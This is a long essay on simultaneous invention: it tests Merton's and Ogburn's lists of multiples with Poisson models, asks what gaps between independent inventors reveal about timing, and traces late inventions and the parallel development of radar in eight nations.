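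Lemley cites a 1983 article by the sociologists Augustine Brannigan and Richard Wanner for a more sceptical reading of the history. They emphasised communication among scientists, so the number of multiples depends partly on how fast news travels. Defenders of the thesis can accept this because it means the counts are too low.

In a 1924 review of Ogburn's book, the psychologist Floyd Allport complained that it had no list of singletons, inventions made by only one person, for comparison. Ogburn had already said that such a list would mean little. It is harder to answer Allport's other point, that even if several geniuses have an idea at once, somebody must still have the capacity to conceive it. Hall and Héroult might both have been exceptional, as Newton and Leibniz were.

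### An attempt to measure contact

Historians usually can't tell whether inventors were in contact unless somebody sued. *The determinants of parallel invention* (Kang and Bekkers, 2022) examines a setting where contact is partly observable, the committee that designs the radio technology for mobile phone networks. Engineers from competing firms meet about every two months, and the committee publishes its documents and attendance lists. The firms patent nearly everything they invent for the standard. The data cover 77 meetings between 1999 and 2010, with 939 participants from 53 firms, and 14,510 related American patent applications.

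They then compared the applications in pairs, checking whether the firms had filed both after the same meeting, so that the inventors had the same information about the problems to solve, and whether inventors of both had attended that meeting in person. They used a language model to compare the wording of the patent claims and score each pair's similarity from 0 to 1. The average over some 64 million pairs was 0.61. With other factors held constant, shared information raised the score by only 0.001, while attendance raised it by 0.018, about a fifth of the typical spread between pairs.

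They also used a stricter measure, counting only pairs in which a patent examiner had cited one application as a reason to reject the other. This happened to about one pair in 10,000. Shared information and attendance each raised the chance by roughly one or two in 10,000, which is tiny in absolute terms but at least as large as the average. In the published version of the study, Kang, Bekkers and Ohyama (2024) again found that personal exchange had a stronger and more robust effect than shared information.

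The results don't isolate the effect of training. Kang and Bekkers assumed that the engineers had similar educations, which is plausible, but did not compare engineers with different ones. Engineers also go to the same meeting because they work on the same problems, so they might have written similar patents without speaking to each other. The study could not detect stolen ideas or discussions between meetings. Still, it gives reason for caution about treating two inventors as independent just because they worked for different firms, particularly in a field where everyone meets six times a year.

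### What passes a strict test

A strict test would require that both people made a working version on the same principle, and that neither got the solution from the other. Hall and Héroult pass. Bell and Gray used the same principle, but Gray had no working telephone in February 1876, and Bell may have used Gray's design when he first got his own to work. The nine names listed for the telescope might reduce to one pair, Lippershey and Metius. Langley fails because his machine did not fly with a pilot, and Coster fails for lack of evidence that he printed anything.

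These entries are famous, and some are notorious for their disputes, so we can't use them to estimate how many of the 148 would fail. But they show that the list shouldn't be treated as 148 independent coincidences. The defensible claim is that two people sometimes reach the same working solution without taking it from each other, especially where nature allows few solutions. An entry that passes only a looser test can still show that several people wanted the same thing, or thought of it, at about the same time.

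## Could chance alone produce so many coincidences?

Even Hall and Héroult's simultaneous invention might be a coincidence. If enough people work on enough problems, some of them will happen to solve the same one at about the same time. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price quantified this idea in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), and the psychologist Dean Simonton, whose list of multiples came up earlier, developed it in a series of papers from 1978 onwards.

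### Price's apples

Price imagined 1,000 apples on a tree and 1,000 blindfolded people who each grab one at random. The apples stand for possible discoveries and the people for scientists. Each person misses a given apple 999 times out of 1,000, so the chance that everyone misses it is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.368. About 368 apples therefore have no hand on them. Another 368 have one hand, 184 have two, 61 have three, 15 have four and about 4 have more.

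Nothing made the pickers choose the same apples, yet 264 apples have at least two pickers. Only 368 of the 1,000 pickers have an apple to themselves. If scientists made discoveries this way, most would have a rival, even though more than a third of the possible discoveries would remain unmade.

Of Merton's 264 multiples, 179 had two makers, 51 had three, 17 had four, 6 had five and 11 had six or more. Price compared counts like these with those from his apple example, and the two are quite close up to four makers.

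The pattern is a Poisson distribution, which describes how often something happens when there are many opportunities and each has a small chance. Suppose *n* people try to make a discovery and each has a small chance *p* of succeeding. The average number of successes is μ = *np*, and the probability that exactly *k* people succeed is approximately

P(*k*) = μ^*k* × e^(−μ) / *k*!

Here e is about 2.718, and *k*! means *k* multiplied by every whole number below it down to 1, so 3! is 6. The mean for the apples is 1, because there are as many pickers as apples.

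The probability of a doublet is μ²e^(−μ)/2 and that of a triplet is μ³e^(−μ)/6, so the ratio of triplets to doublets is μ/3. In the apple example, μ is 1, and the ratio of 61 triplets to 184 doublets is about a third.

The total number of possible discoveries cancels out of this ratio, so a historian who has only a list of multiples can estimate the mean and use it to work out how many discoveries had one maker or none. This seems to get around the problem that Ogburn, Thomas and Merton never counted the pool their examples came from, but the estimates are reliable only to the extent that one Poisson distribution fits every discovery.

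### What the counts imply

Merton's 51 triplets and 179 doublets give a mean of 3 × 51/179, or about 0.85, discoverers per possible discovery. With that mean, 43% of possible discoveries are never made, 36% are made by only one person each, and the remaining 21% are made by two or more people.

Simonton's counts give a similar result. In a 1979 paper he analysed 579 multiples, including 449 doublets and 104 triplets, which imply a mean of about 0.69 makers per possible discovery. At that mean, half of the possible discoveries go unmade, 35% have one maker and 15% have more than one. The formula also predicts 18 discoveries with four makers, which matches his count.

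Simonton's Poisson curve is odd evidence that inventions are inevitable, because an inevitable discovery needs a high mean. Kelly reports the curve as confirmation, arguing that if discoveries were inevitable, the people who make them should be interchangeable. But for a discovery to have a 95% chance of being made, the mean has to be about 3, and at that level triplets are as common as doublets. With a mean of 5, there would be five triplets for every three doublets. Merton found 3.5 doublets for every triplet. If the single Poisson distribution is right, a typical discovery was a little more likely than not to be made, and 63% of the discoveries people made were singletons.

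Even if one person has a 5% chance of making a discovery and another has a 0.1% chance, the number of successes still follows a Poisson distribution very closely, as long as everyone's chance is small and they work independently. So the curve isn't evidence that scientists are interchangeable either.

The chance model still requires prerequisites. Nobody in 1850 could have stumbled on the integrated circuit. In *Abstracts 400-599*, a collection of summaries of his own work, Simonton accepts that political, economic and scientific conditions affect how much creative work people do and how good it is. He rejects the extreme view that circumstances explain everything and individual psychology is irrelevant. In his account, prerequisites make a discovery possible, and luck plays a large part in how many people make it.

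### When news stops the rivals

Merton held that all discoveries are in principle multiples, which is incompatible with 43% of them going unmade. His defenders reasonably reply that the pickers in Price's model all reach up at the same moment, while scientists often stop when they hear that someone else has succeeded, so the discovery is recorded as a singleton.

Merton argued that scientists' anxiety about priority shows that they expect someone else to make the same discovery first if they don't hurry. The historian John Hedley Brooke considers this one of Merton's more plausible arguments. Kelly quotes the mathematician Jacques Hadamard, who dropped a set of questions after seeing several other authors begin to follow the same line. Such behaviour is evidence that many singletons had rivals, but people also hurry when the risk of being beaten is small. The scientists in Hagstrom's survey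 faced a risk of only about 2.5% per project.

The calculation could change completely if people stop working on a discovery once they hear that someone has made it. Suppose that every possible discovery is made, and that on average 0.57 other people finish the same work before they hear about it. If the number of these extra people follows a Poisson distribution, the ratio of triplets to doublets is half of 0.57, or 0.285, which matches Merton's list. Under these assumptions, 57% of discoveries have one recorded discoverer and 43% have more than one.

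The same 179 doublets and 51 triplets are therefore consistent with scientists missing 43% of the discoveries they could make or missing none. Simonton found much the same when he simulated six versions of the chance model in 1986. Some allowed scientists to learn of each other's successes and failures, or varied the chance of success. The versions produced similar distributions of multiples but different numbers of discoveries that nobody made, which he called "nulltons" and which no list can include.

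Potter found that 38% of major inventions had parallel successes or near-successes. The single Poisson distribution predicts that 37% of the discoveries people actually made would have more than one discoverer, and the version with news predicts 43%. Potter's figure depends on too many judgement calls to show which model fits better.

Clancy estimated how likely an idea is to remain unpublished if a scientist drops it. He took the 2% to 3% chance of being scooped during a project and assumed that a project lasts a year. If that chance stayed the same every year, there would be a 54% to 67% chance that nobody else had published the idea twenty years later. If projects take two years, the chance is 74% to 82%. This is better evidence of missed discoveries than the shape of Merton's list, because it starts from a measured rate. But Clancy warns that the chance of being scooped may rise or fall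 as a field develops, and that his calculation treats all ideas alike.

### One average for every discovery

The assumption that all discoveries have the same mean is easy to test, because it predicts how many should have four, five, or six or more discoverers. It fits Merton's list poorly. With a mean of 0.85, the list should include about 11 discoveries with four discoverers, 2 with five, and practically none with six or more, but it has 17, 6 and 11.

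A more realistic model would let the mean vary with a problem's importance. Suppose there are 220 important problems that many people work on, with a mean of 2, and 3,600 ordinary ones with a mean of 0.3. The table compares the results with Merton's counts.

| Number of makers | Merton's count | One mean of 0.85 | 220 problems with a mean of 2 and 3,600 with a mean of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Unknown | 490 | 2,700 |
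| One | Unknown | 420 | 860 |
| Two | 179 | 179 | 180 |
| Three | 51 | 51 | 52 |
| Four | 17 | 11 | 21 |
| Five | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Six or more | 11 | 0.3 | 4 |

A model with two groups of discoveries, important and ordinary, fits the upper end of the list much better, though not perfectly. In it, about 71% of all possible discoveries go unmade, far more than before, but nearly all of these are ordinary. People make 86% of the important discoveries and only 26% of the ordinary ones. The important discoveries are about 6% of the pool but provide half of the multiples.

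Merton would then be nearly right about important discoveries and badly wrong about the rest. Other group sizes and means would fit about as well, so these percentages mean little. But any model in which some problems attract far more people than others supports a similar conclusion. The evidence from proteins suggests that real problems differ by much more than these two groups do. If the 2.9% of proteins with more than one independent discovery came from a single Poisson distribution, its mean would be only about 0.06.

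Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, tested the Poisson distribution on more data. They used Merton's list, a list of Simonton's (1,434 cases by their count), 880 cases from the Protein Data Bank, and 624 groups of breakthrough papers from a large citation database. All four datasets had a long tail, meaning more discoveries had many independent discoverers than a Poisson distribution predicts.

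Their own groups are the weakest of the four. They found these groups using the disruption index, which is high when later papers cite a paper without also citing its references. They treated highly disruptive papers that had displaced the same older work as versions of one discovery. For example, James Watson and Francis Crick's paper on the structure of DNA and one by Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling both displaced Linus Pauling and Robert Corey's incorrect model. But Watson and Crick had seen Franklin's X-ray results before they built their model, so the two papers were not independent.

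The index can also miss real multiples. According to *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025), if one of two simultaneous papers cites the other, the index treats later papers that cite both as relying on older work, which makes the paper that cites the other look less disruptive than it was.

These problems don't affect the older lists, which also have long tails. Li and colleagues concluded that the result undermines Merton's mathematics but supports his claim that discoveries are inevitable. The second conclusion doesn't follow, because a long tail is what one would expect if a few problems attract many people and most attract hardly anyone. The long tail is good evidence that the popular problems would have been solved without any one person, but it is not evidence about the others.

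The tail may also be partly a result of how discoveries were labeled. A broad label can include more claimants, as with the nine names in Ogburn's entry for the telescope, and make a doublet look much larger. Such errors also affect the mean. If 20 of Merton's 51 triplets were really doublets, the mean would fall from 0.85 to 0.47, and the share of discoveries that nobody made would rise from 43% to 63%.

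### Eminent scientists and multiples

Simonton also found, as Kelly reports, that more eminent scientists had taken part in more multiples. He measured eminence by how many pages encyclopaedias devote to each scientist. The physicist Lord Kelvin was involved in about 30 multiples.

Eminent scientists have more discoveries that coincide with someone else's. If their main contribution were seeing things nobody else can, their discoveries should more often be singletons. Simonton's explanation is that they make more attempts. Each attempt has some chance of success, and each success has some chance of coinciding with another person's, so people who make more attempts have more of both. Kelly compares this to a lottery in which the greatest discoverers buy lots of tickets.

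The calculation works reasonably well for Kelvin. At Hagstrom's rate of 2.5% per project, a scientist with 20 projects would share an average of 0.5 results with someone else. Kelvin published more than 600 papers, and if each were a separate project, he would have shared about 15 results. Kelly points out that great discoverers tend to work in areas that attract many rivals, so Kelvin's choice of problems could explain most of the gap between 15 and his actual number.

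But a scientist who succeeded twice as often per attempt would also take part in twice as many multiples, so the count can't show whether a scientist made more attempts or was more skilful. Simonton has argued elsewhere that prolific scientists succeed about as often per attempt as their colleagues, and the explanation based on attempts depends on that. Historians also read the notebooks of famous scientists more carefully than those of other scientists. They found unpublished multiples in the notebooks of Cavendish and the mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss, and nobody has searched the papers of obscure chemists in the same way.

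In the chance model, extra attempts lead to many more discoveries when the mean is low. With a mean of 0.85, people make 57% of the possible discoveries. If there were twice as many people, or each tried twice as often, the mean would be 1.7 and they would make 82%.

Each additional team working on a problem adds less to the chance of solving it. Merton wanted to know how much duplicated effort is worth paying for, and admitted that he had barely formulated the question. In the simplest version of the chance model, if each team has a 10% chance of solving a problem, ten teams have a 65% chance between them, twenty have 88% and thirty have 96%. Another ten would add less than three percentage points. Thirty teams would produce three solutions on average, so two of them would look wasteful afterwards. But a funder who paid for only ten teams to avoid that waste would have about a 35% chance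 of getting no solution.

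## What does the gap between independent inventors reveal about timing?

Price's apple-pickers all reach up at the same moment, so his model has no dates, but the argument from simultaneous invention depends on them. When two people make the same thing a few months apart, the argument is that it had only just become possible. That is right if a short gap between the inventors means that the first of them came soon after the invention became possible.

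### If the success rate never changes

Suppose an invention becomes possible on some date, and from then on people succeed in making it at a constant rate of *h* per year. The chance that nobody has made it after *t* years is e^(−*ht*). The average wait for the first success is 1/*h* years, or five years if *h* is 0.2.

If the rate of success, *h*, is constant, the chance of success next year doesn't depend on how many years have passed. So if everyone else keeps working after the first success, the average time until the second is 1/*h*, the same as the average wait for the first. Historians could therefore estimate that wait from the gap between the two successes, which is easier to find out.

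Even in this model, a single gap is a rough guide to the wait. The chance that the wait is more than *k* times the gap is 1/(*k* + 1), so in one case out of eleven the wait is over ten times the gap.

Lists of near ties are even less reliable. If 1,000 inventions each have a success rate of 0.05 a year, the average wait is twenty years. For about 49 of them, a second inventor will succeed within a year of the first by luck alone. The average wait for those 49 is the same as for the other 951, but only those 49 would end up on a list of multiples.

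The gap also depends on how many people are working on the problem. If only two equally able people are trying, their combined success rate halves once the first succeeds, so the average gap is twice the average wait for the first success. When dozens are trying, losing one hardly changes the combined rate.

### If demand arrives late

The assumption of a constant rate is the weakest part of the model. Suppose a machine becomes possible in 1800 but hardly anyone wants it, so the success rate is only 0.002 a year. There is an 89% chance that nobody will have built it by 1860. Then a new industry needs the machine, and the rate jumps to 0.5 a year. On average, the first working machine appears in 1862 and the second in 1864. Anyone who assumed a constant rate would infer from the two-year gap that the first machine took about two years to appear, when it took sixty-two.

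If the machine had instead needed an alloy that nobody could make before 1860, the inventors' dates could have been the same, but the wait really would have been two years.

When independent inventors succeed too close together for chance to explain, that is good evidence of a common cause, but the cause could be a new component or new demand. To find out which, a historian has to date the prerequisites separately from the invention. Radar is a good test case because suitable radio parts and the threat of long-range bombers both arrived in the years before eight nations developed it.

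Merton included both causes in his conditions for inevitability, but other writers have emphasised one or the other. Schmookler made the best-known case for demand, in *Invention and Economic Growth*. He compared American patents on railway equipment and other capital goods with investment in those goods, and found that patenting tended to rise and fall after investment did. He also studied the histories of more than 900 important inventions in farming, petroleum refining, papermaking and railways, and found no clear instance of a scientific discovery or an earlier invention being the stimulus. Where the histories included a stimulus, it was usually an expensive problem or a chance to make money.

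Schmookler's patents are better evidence of how much people invented than of when an invention first became possible. Most of them covered improvements to technologies that already worked, such as railway couplings, so the prerequisites were already in place. Demand could have determined how many couplings people patented in 1880 and still had little effect on when the first locomotive was built. The economist Nathan Rosenberg made a related objection in *Science, Invention and Economic Growth* (1974). People had wanted cures for infectious diseases for centuries but got them only after bacteriology developed.

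S. Colum Gilfillan's *The Sociology of Invention* (1935) combined the two views. He thought inventions built up from many small improvements, and he saw no sign that any important one had needed a particular genius. But he also noticed that a strong need often leads people to several different devices that do the same job. He later gave the example of landing aircraft in fog, and listed many possible solutions.

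If several people solve the same problem at about the same time with different mechanisms, they were probably responding to the same need. If they use the same mechanism soon after a new part comes on sale, the part is the more likely explanation. Neither pattern is conclusive, because a new need can also lead everyone to the same cheap part.

Gilfillan also measured delays for nineteen inventions that a poll had ranked among the most useful of 1888 to 1913. On average, 176 years passed between the first mention of the idea and the first working model or patent. Practical use took another 24 years, commercial success 14 more and important use 12 more. Most of the 176 years don't count as waiting in the sense used here, because the prerequisites didn't exist for much of that time. But with delays this long, the date of an early idea is a poor guide to when a machine will work.

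### Inventions that came late

The hot-air balloon is probably the clearest example of an invention that came long after its materials were available. Joseph and Étienne Montgolfier, whose family made paper, launched a large one in public in June 1783. They made it of sackcloth lined with paper and filled it with hot air from a fire of straw and wool, all of which were old materials. The Chinese had flown small paper lanterns on the same principle for centuries, and in 1709 a priest, Bartolomeu de Gusmão, flew a small paper balloon indoors for the king of Portugal.

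The price of cloth may have put off private experimenters, because a balloon big enough to carry people needed several hundred square metres of it, and cloth was expensive before the textile industry grew. But price can't have stopped a government or a rich patron, since a large warship of the time carried several times as much canvas. Advances in chemistry may also explain the timing. Chemists had recently discovered that gases differ in weight, and Joseph Montgolfier had read about Joseph Priestley's experiments. But the Montgolfier brothers succeeded without a correct theory, since they thought their fire produced a special light gas. The new chemistry probably helped mainly by making people think about light gases. If so, the balloon had been possible for at least several decades, and what changed was how many people were interested.

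The balloon's short gap is also misleading. Ogburn pairs the Montgolfiers with Rittenhouse and Hopkins, also in 1783, but the American claim rests on a doubtful story about a flight in Philadelphia at the very end of that year, after news from France had spread. Jacques Charles flew a hydrogen balloon in Paris in August, but he had started because of reports of the Montgolfiers' flight. There is therefore no convincing independent second inventor on record, and nobody knows how long the next one would have taken.

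The bicycle took longer still, though the length of the wait depends on which version counts. In 1817 Karl von Drais, a German forestry official, built a wooden machine with two wheels in line, which the rider pushed along with his feet. A good wheelwright could have made one centuries earlier. Pedals came only in the 1860s, although people had used cranks since antiquity. The wait was fairly short for the modern design of the 1880s, which people bought in large numbers. It had a chain to the rear wheel and relied on wire-spoked wheels, ball bearings and precise metal chains, most of which had become good enough only in the previous twenty years.

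The historian Hans-Erhard Lessing has argued that bad harvests after the eruption of Mount Tambora in 1815 made horses expensive to feed, so Drais looked for a substitute. This explains his timing by demand, but there is little direct evidence of his motive. Others think the machine didn't come earlier because bad roads would have made it nearly useless in most places. Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technology, considered these and other explanations in *Why Did We Wait So Long for the Bicycle?* (2019). He gave some weight to materials and to the many rounds of design needed, but thought the deeper causes were economic and cultural, since for most of history few people spent time tinkering with inventions. The dates fit all of these explanations, so I can't rank them by dates alone.

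The air-filled tyre shows how late demand can lengthen the gap between independent inventors. Robert Thomson patented one in Britain in 1845 and fitted it to carriages, but found few buyers. John Dunlop, who didn't know of Thomson's tyre, made one for his son's tricycle in Belfast in the late 1880s, just as bicycles were becoming popular. Although the gap was over forty years, cyclists would have had the tyre just as soon without Thomson.

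The timing of Mendel's laws is harder to explain. His experiments needed pea plants that bred true, a garden and a willingness to count thousands of peas. In the 1820s the English gardener John Goss crossed peas and saw a lost seed colour return in a later generation, but he did not work out the ratios. The discovery was therefore possible at least forty years before Mendel presented his results in 1865 and published them in 1866. Nobody repeated the discovery until 1900, when de Vries, Correns and Tschermak all published between March and June.

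A constant success rate can't explain why three men rediscovered Mendel's laws within three months in 1900. At a rate of one success every 35 years, the chance that two more would follow the second within three months would be about 1 in 40,000. Something must have changed between 1865 and 1900, unless the three men influenced one another, which they probably did to some extent. Correns wrote up his results in a hurry after receiving a paper by de Vries, and historians have questioned whether de Vries found the ratios before he read Mendel.

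The supply explanation is that microscopists had meanwhile described how chromosomes divide, which made Mendel's ratios much easier to believe. But Mendel did his experiments without knowing about chromosomes, so the discovery didn't require this knowledge. The demand explanation is that by the 1890s biologists were arguing over whether species change gradually or in jumps, and crossing plants was a way to find out. This fits the jump in the success rate better. The historian Robert Olby offered a third explanation in *Mendel No Mendelian?* (1979), arguing that Mendel was mainly studying hybrids and whether they could form new species, and that the botanists of 1900 read their own theory of heredity into his paper. If Olby is right, the 35-year gap is partly between work on two different questions.

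Merton noted that a published discovery can go unnoticed until someone makes it again, and that several discoverers are more likely to be heard than one. Having several rediscoverers probably helped Mendel's work gain recognition in 1900.

People write about these cases because the inventions came late, so the cases are as unrepresentative as the famous near ties. They show that an invention can be delayed for decades, but not how often this happens.

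### Gaps that people have measured

Ogburn's list gives dates for at least two claimants in 128 of its 148 entries. Using the first year of any date range, the two earliest dates fall in the same year in 48 of these entries, one year apart in 10, two to ten years apart in 39, and more than ten years apart in 31. The median gap is three years, but a few very long gaps raise the average to nearly ten. The longest is 147 years, for a method of calculating logarithms.

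No single success rate fits this spread. With a median gap of three years, a constant rate would produce a gap of more than twenty years about once in 100 entries, but the list has fourteen among its 128. Ogburn wrote in a footnote that most of the widely separated dates have "special explanations", and gave Mendel and phosphorus as examples. He had a point about phosphorus, because Hennig Brand kept his method secret and the two later claimants had some idea of his starting material. But nobody has searched the short gaps for special explanations with the same care.

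The gaps also become shorter over time.

| Earliest date in the entry | Entries with two dates | Both in the same year | Median gap | More than ten years apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1700 | 26 | 4 | 9.5 years | 12 |
| 1700–1799 | 26 | 7 | 3 years | 10 |
| 1800–1899 | 76 | 37 | 1 year | 9 |

In his 1961 paper, Merton studied 264 multiples, which are discoveries made independently by more than one person. About a fifth of them fell within a single year, and about a third spanned ten years or more.

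Gaps could have shortened because the wait for inventions got shorter. Ogburn expected this, since he thought a larger stock of tools and knowledge makes it easier for equally able people to invent. But faster news would also shorten the gaps on the list. Suppose the success rate is 0.05 a year and rivals stop when they hear of the first success. If the news takes ten years to reach them, the recorded gaps will average about four and a half years. If it takes two years, they will average just under one, though the average wait is twenty years in both cases.

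In *Convergence*, Kelly says that the gaps between independent inventors have shrunk over the centuries. But he also says that the record leaves out many long gaps, because once a discovery is well known, historians treat later independent versions as confirmations of it, however the later person arrived at them.

Kelly cites a study of patent priority disputes, which he attributes to the economist Adam Jaffe. In 45% of cases, both parties could prove that they had a working model within six months of each other, and in 70% within a year. Kelly gives neither the paper's title nor the number of disputes, so these figures are second-hand. They closely fit a constant rate of success for second inventors. If 55% have not succeeded after six months, then 55% of those, or 30% of the total, should still not have succeeded after a year, which matches the reported 70% who had. At that rate, the average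 gap would be about ten months.

The American patent office compared applications that were pending at about the same time, or that came soon after a rival's patent. An inventor who was fifteen years late would have received an ordinary rejection and never appeared in the sample. The figures are therefore good evidence that close races happen among people in disputes, but they don't show that inventions usually wait ten months, and they are very weak evidence of how long those inventions had been possible.

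### How long a lost idea stays lost

A better way to estimate the success rate is to count how many inventions get a second inventor before the news spreads, because this includes inventions with no rival. Clancy did this for ordinary research, converting a 2% to 3% yearly chance of being scooped into a 54% to 67% chance that an abandoned idea would still be unpublished after twenty years. At those rates the average gap would be 33 to 50 years, far longer than the gaps on any list of multiples.

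He thinks important ideas attract many times as many people as ordinary ones. If each had a 10% chance per year of being found again, only 12% would still lack a second discoverer after twenty years, and the average gap would be about ten years. The 10% is an illustration, because nobody has measured the figure for important papers. His upper limit for patents is much lower, at 8% a decade, or about 0.8% a year, which would leave 85% without a second inventor after twenty years.

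Potter's count of major inventions allows a similar estimate. He found parallel successes or near-successes for 38% of them. If rivals typically had two years before news of the first success stopped them, the success rate was about 0.24 a year and the average wait about four years. If they had ten years, the rate was about 0.05 a year and the average wait about 21 years. So even for major inventions, the best available count is compatible with average waits of a few years or a couple of decades.

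Clancy's calculation gives every idea the same chance of being found. If the chances vary around the same average, a typical idea is less likely to be found. Suppose that a fifth of ideas are popular and have an 11% yearly chance of being found, while the rest have a 0.5% chance. The average is 2.6%, well within his range, but 74% of the ideas would remain unfound after twenty years, compared with 59% if every idea had a 2.6% chance. Nearly all the popular ideas would have been found, but most of the others would not. This fits his view that the main trunk of knowledge is robust while the branches and twigs are not.

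### Losing an inventor and adding a faster one

If the first inventor had never lived, the invention would have been delayed by the gap between the first and second inventors. A faster inventor could have brought it forward, at that step, by at most the wait between when it became possible and when it was first made. The gap and the wait are easy to confuse, but one is evidence about the other only if the success rate was constant.

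Hall and Héroult found the same process for making aluminium in 1886, so losing either of them would have delayed it by a few months at most. But chemists had already separated aluminium from a molten salt with electric current in 1854, though their batteries made the metal far too expensive. Practical dynamos, which made cheap current, came on the market in the early 1870s, and cryolite, the mineral in which both men dissolved the aluminium oxide, had been known since about 1800. If the dynamo was the last prerequisite, the process was possible about fifteen years before anyone found it, and a quicker chemist might have avoided most of that delay.

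In the constant-rate model, adding an inventor with a success rate of *a* cuts the average wait from 1/*h* to 1/(*h* + *a*). If everyone else together has a rate of 0.1 per year, the average wait is ten years. A newcomer as productive as all of them combined would cut it to five years, and one ten times as productive would cut it to about eleven months. No newcomer could save more than ten years on average, because the wait begins only when the invention becomes possible. To save more, they would also have to speed up the prerequisites, each of which had its own wait.

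The same ten-year wait can occur with a gap of almost any length between independent inventors. The gap for the balloon is unknown, but it could have been invented at least several decades earlier. The gap for Mendel's laws was 35 years, but losing Mendel would have delayed genetics very little, since hardly anyone used his results before 1900. Someone who understood his paper in 1866 could have brought genetics forward by most of those 35 years without discovering anything themselves.

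## Why did eight nations develop radar in the same decade?

By 1939, teams in the United States, Germany, Britain, the Soviet Union, France, Italy, the Netherlands and Japan had found ways to detect distant ships or aircraft by radio, most of them in secret.

### How pulse radar works

Radar is short for "radio detection and ranging". A pulse radar sends out a short burst of radio waves and times the echo. Radio waves travel about 300,000 km a second, and the burst has to go out and back, so the distance to the target is that speed multiplied by half the delay. An echo that arrives one millisecond after the burst has come from about 150 km away.

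An error of a millionth of a second in timing the echo makes the measured distance wrong by 150 m. Engineers timed echoes precisely enough with a cathode-ray tube, the kind of screen later used in television sets. Each radio burst started a spot of light moving across the screen at a steady speed. The echo made the spot jump, and the operator read the distance from where it jumped.

Producing enough power was harder. The burst spreads out on its way to the target and the echo spreads out again on its way back, so the strength of the echo falls with the fourth power of the distance, and doubling a set's range takes sixteen times the power.

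Radio can also reveal an aircraft without pulses. If a transmitter runs continuously, a distant receiver picks up both the direct wave and a weaker one reflected by the aircraft. As the aircraft moves, the two waves alternately reinforce and cancel each other, which makes the received signal fluctuate. The operator can tell that something is there but not how far away it is, because a continuous wave has no pulse to time. Most of the national programmes began with this method.

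### The eight programmes

| Country | Main groups | First detection of an aircraft | First pulse set | First deployment | Contact with the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Naval Research Laboratory; separately, the Army Signal Corps | June 1930 | December 1934 | January 1939, on one battleship | The army had the navy's early results but seems not to have used them |
| Germany | Rudolf Kühnhold's naval institute and the firm GEMA; later Telefunken and Lorenz | October 1934 | May 1935 | By September 1939 | Bought Dutch and American valves |
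| Britain | Robert Watson-Watt's team for the Air Ministry | February 1935 | June 1935 | 1938 | Knew of no foreign radar |
| Netherlands | Philips; separately, an armed forces laboratory | 1938 or earlier | 1935, with a large plate as the target | 1940 | Philips sold magnetrons abroad |
| Soviet Union | Institutes in Leningrad and Kharkiv | January or July 1934 (accounts differ) | 1936, but it could not measure distance directly | 1940 | Worked alone until it received Allied sets during the war |
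| Italy | Ugo Tiberio and Nello Carrara at a military institute | No firm date; a continuous-wave set in 1936 | 1937 | 1941 | Almost no help from Germany |
| France | Pierre David's national laboratory; the company CSF | 1934 | 1938–39 | 1939–40, a few stations | Read an American article of 1933; shared valve research with a British firm |
| Japan | Kinjiro Okabe; the navy's research institute; NEC | 1936 | 1941 | 1941 | Officers saw German and captured British sets in Germany from 1940 |

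The American, German and British pulse sets first worked within about six months of each other. Raymond Watson's *Radar Origins Worldwide* (2009) counts only equipment that measured both distance and direction, and on that basis ranks the United States first, Britain second and Germany third. Germany's set worked a month before Britain's, but in May 1935 it detected woods 15 km away across a bay and had trouble finding a nearby ship. It tracked ships well only after GEMA rebuilt the receiver. Britain's set detected a flying boat 27 km away that June.

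Watson counts eight countries that developed radar independently before the war, plus Hungary soon after it began. Gaspare Galati and Piet van Genderen, introducing a special issue of URSI's *Radio Science Bulletin* (2016), count at least ten in the mid-1930s and date the invention of radar to 1904. They also argue that the literature favours the winners of the war, and found that only 21 of the 325 pages in S. S. Swords's *Technical History of the Beginnings of Radar* (1986) cover the beginnings of radar in France, Italy, Japan, the Soviet Union, the Netherlands and Hungary combined. Some of the missing history can't be recovered, because the original Italian documents on naval and airborne radar did not survive the war.

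National pride has distorted the record elsewhere too. Galati and van Genderen reject the story that Guglielmo Marconi built the world's first radar station in 1935. The American Physical Society's *Sir Robert Watson-Watt* describes the British demonstration of February 1935 as the first practical radio system for detecting aircraft. But between 1931 and 1933, the US Naval Research Laboratory had detected a small aircraft about 75 km away.

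The eight programmes were also not fully independent of one another. Japan built its pulse set after its officers had seen sets built elsewhere, and Watson thinks that neither Japanese nor Soviet radar matured until engineers there had British and American equipment to study. An article in an American journal prompted France to restart its air-warning work. The United States, Germany and Britain are the safest to count as separate inventors of pulse radar.

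### When the parts became available

Heinrich Hertz showed in the late 1880s that metal reflects radio waves, so the basic physics was nearly fifty years old when the first pulse radar sets were built. The technique of timing an echo was newer. In 1925 Gregory Breit and Merle Tuve, at the Carnegie Institution of Washington, sent radio pulses upwards and timed their return to measure the height of the ionosphere, a layer of electrically charged air that reflects radio waves.

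Their target was a vast reflector at least 100 km up, and their pulses lasted a large fraction of a millisecond. Pulses that long are useless for detecting aircraft, because the transmitter is still running when an echo returns from anything within several tens of kilometres. Radar needed pulses ten to a hundred times shorter.

A short pulse needs a receiver that accepts a wide band of frequencies, with a width of roughly one divided by the length of the pulse. For the 10-microsecond pulses of the American navy's first set, that is about 100 kHz, ten times what a broadcast receiver needed for speech and music. A good television picture needs a megahertz or more, and in the early 1930s television engineers developed valves and circuits that could amplify such a band. Television also brought better cathode-ray tubes. Watson-Watt had used an oscilloscope to display radio signals from lightning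 since 1923, but sharp, high-vacuum tubes that ran at low voltages became widely available only in the early 1930s.

Power at short wavelengths came last. Broadcasters had run transmitters at tens of kilowatts since the mid-1920s, but mostly on wavelengths of hundreds of metres. Ordinary valves failed at very short wavelengths because the electrons took too long to cross them. In 1933 Kühnhold tried and failed to detect ships with a valve that produced a tenth of a watt at 13.5 cm. As late as 1937 the Naval Research Laboratory used 1.5 m because its valves did not work at shorter wavelengths.

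Pulsing eased the problem. The British transmitter of 1935 sent 25 pulses a second, each 25 microseconds long, so it was on for only 1/1,600 of the time. It could reach a peak power of 100 kW with an average power of about 60 W.

A radar small enough to go on a ship or an aircraft therefore became possible around 1934, when the American company RCA began selling "acorn" valves, tiny tubes that worked at wavelengths below a metre. German, Dutch and Soviet engineers soon bought them for their receivers, although their countries shared no information about radar. GEMA's first pulse set also used a magnetron, a valve that produces very short waves, from Philips in the Netherlands.

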